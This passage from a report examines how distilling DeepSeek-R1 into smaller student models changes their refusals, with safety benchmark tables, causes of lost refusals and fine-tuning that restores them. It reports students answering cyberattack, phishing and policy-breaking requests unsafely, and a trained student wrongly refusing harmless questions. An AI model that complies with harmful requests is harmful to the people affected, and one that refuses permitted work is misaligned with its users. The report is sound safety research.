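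Ten examples were therefore enough to pass on much of a behaviour that depends partly on ten of R1's 14,848 routed experts. However, the stock answers are unusually easy to copy, and the ten examples made up about 1 per cent of this small transfer set. One per cent of the roughly 800,000 samples used for R1's students would be about 8,000. It is unclear whether a student needs a minimum number of examples or a minimum share.

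Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the real transfer set contained a few censored answers, which would explain the few cases they found. But the students' immediate teacher may not have censored much. As described earlier, DeepSeek-AI trained R1 itself on a set of the same size, with answers written by a partly trained version of R1. Dahlke and colleagues say that R1's training against harmful responses came in the final stages. If DeepSeek-AI used the same set for the students, they may have learned from answers written before R1 acquired most of its political refusals.

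### How safely R1 and its students answer harmful requests

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gives unsafe answers to more than 20 per cent of test prompts on its own, and to around 10 per cent when an external system screens its conversations. A student trained on R1's outputs wouldn't benefit from that screening unless the developer had used the system to filter the transfer set.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, its 70-billion-parameter student and Llama 3.3 70B, the model the student was made from. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

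| Test | R1 (teacher) | Student | Llama 3.3 (student's original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 43.2 | 70.4 |
| Conversations that attempt phishing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The student was less safe than its original model, Llama 3.3, on every test. On cyberattacks it scored between Llama 3.3 and R1, as we would expect if it had learned some of R1's willingness to help. But on policy violations and code misuse it did worse than both. Imitating R1 faithfully wouldn't produce that result, so the student had probably lost some of its own refusals without picking up R1's. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning weakened the original model's safety training. Results varied by category, with the student more than 20 points less safe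 than Llama 3.3 in some, such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hateful content.

Results in Chinese are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares all six students with the models it lists as their originals. The figures for R1 below come from subtracting the students' results from a published average that includes R1.

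| | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 67.6% | 0.7% |
| Original models (average) | 60.7% | 5.6% |
| Students (average) | 59.4% | 3.1% |

On average, the students refused slightly less often than the original models but also gave fewer harmful answers. The weakest original, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, gave harmful answers to 15.8 per cent of the questions, while its student did so for 7.1 per cent. Two larger Qwen models had given none, and their students gave harmful answers to 1.3 and 0.9 per cent. The percentages imply a test of 463 questions, so those increases amount to six and four answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the smaller and less Chinese-focused models learned something about safety in Chinese from the 800,000 samples.

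All the listed originals are instruction-tuned versions, which have normally had some safety training. If DeepSeek-AI started some students from the plain pre-trained versions instead, those students had few refusals to lose, and comparing them with the instruction-tuned versions doesn't measure what distillation removed. The comparison is most reliable for the 70-billion-parameter student, because both evaluations name the same original for it.

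### Four explanations for lost refusals

A student may fail to refuse because its transfer set contained no harmful requests, because the router never selected the teacher's refusal experts on that set, because fine-tuning overwrote refusals the student already had, or because the student is too small. Different comparisons test each explanation:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
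|---|---|---|
| No harmful requests | Add harmful requests with the teacher's refusals, using a student that has had no safety training | The student learns to refuse |
| Refusal experts not selected | On harmless text, distil two teachers that refuse equally often, one through rarely routed experts and the other through parts that every token uses | Only the second teacher's student refuses |
| Overwriting | Train the student's original model on the same amount of harmless text from another source | It loses about as many refusals |
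| Limited capacity | Add the same safety examples for a small and a large student | Only the large student learns to refuse without losing other skills |

If the transfer set contains harmful requests that the teacher refuses, the router selects the experts those refusals need, so rarely routed experts can't explain a student's failure to learn to refuse. If the set contains only harmless text, unselected experts matter only if the student could otherwise have learned refusals from that text, as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about a digit it had never seen. The router would also have to select the refusal experts rarely on that text, which seems doubtful.

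A distilled student may fail to refuse harmful requests because the transfer set contained none or because distillation overwrote refusals the student already had. The two often occur together, because without harmful requests in the transfer set, the distillation loss does not penalise the student for losing its ability to refuse them. Using a student without safety training rules out overwriting, since it starts with no refusals to lose.

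For R1's political refusals, overwriting is an unlikely explanation. Naseh and colleagues had removed any prompt that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused, so the closely related models from which the two Llama students were trained probably had few such refusals to begin with. The experiment with ten added examples makes limited capacity unlikely too, at least for students with 7 billion parameters or more. The remaining explanation is that the transfer set had hardly any censored answers, either because it had few of the relevant prompts or because the partly trained R1 answered them normally.

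For ordinary harmful requests, overwriting is the better-supported explanation, particularly in the 70-billion-parameter student. It can happen without a teacher of any kind, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety. But none of these evaluations includes a comparable student of a dense teacher, so we can't tell whether an MoE teacher makes the loss of safety worse.

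The evaluations also don't report how many harmful requests the 800,000 samples contained. Anyone with the samples could count them and run R1 over them to see how often it selects Dahlke and colleagues' ten experts.

### What restores refusals

Training on about a thousand examples can restore most refusals of plain harmful requests. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) further trained three of R1's students on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 100 harmless requests. They also included Qwen3-14B, which learned from a different teacher. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 50 plain harmful questions, so each question accounts for 2 percentage points.

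| Safe answers used for training | R1 student, Qwen 7B | R1 student, Llama 8B | R1 student, Qwen 32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 46 | 36 | 4 |
| R1's usual safe answers | 20 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| R1's answers under instructions to check for risks and refuse firmly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o's answers with brief reasoning | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed refusal with no reasoning | 62 | 32 | 26 | 0 |

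The 7B student trained on R1's usual answers still gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had already filtered out unsafe responses, but in many of the rest R1's reasoning wavered before it reached a safe answer, and the students learned to waver too. Instructing R1 to refuse firmly worked much better. R1 could evidently refuse well, but didn't reliably do so by default. A developer should therefore check the quality of the teacher's refusals as well as their number.

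The fixed refusals did not improve the 7B student's safety, although a fixed refusal was the most effective answer in Naseh and colleagues' experiment. Recognising a question about Taiwan, the task in that experiment, is easy, whereas harmful requests vary widely and the student may need to reason about them. Fixed refusals also reduced the 32B student's maths accuracy from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent.

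The better examples had modest side effects. With R1's firm refusals, the 7B student's maths accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.2 per cent, and it wrongly refused 6.7 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, up from 0.8 per cent. The student could learn to refuse and keep nearly all of its mathematical ability, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for its original rate of 60 per cent. Qwen3-14B's low starting rate shows that a distilled model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests, but it does not show whether the model learned this from its teacher.

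More safety training also worked in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. The average refusal rate rose from 59.4 to 66.9 per cent, above the original models' 60.7, and harmful answers fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. Scores on reasoning tests changed little.

All of this training came after distillation. Only Naseh and colleagues mixed the examples into the transfer set, and they tested political refusals, so it isn't known whether mixing them in or training on them afterwards works better for ordinary safety training. Mixing them in should at least reinforce the student's refusals while it learns other things.

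Adding harmful prompts to on-policy distillation may not be enough to restore refusals in a student that has lost them. Reverse KL does little to encourage responses the student almost never writes, so the student might recover refusals very slowly unless it first trains on refusals written by the teacher.
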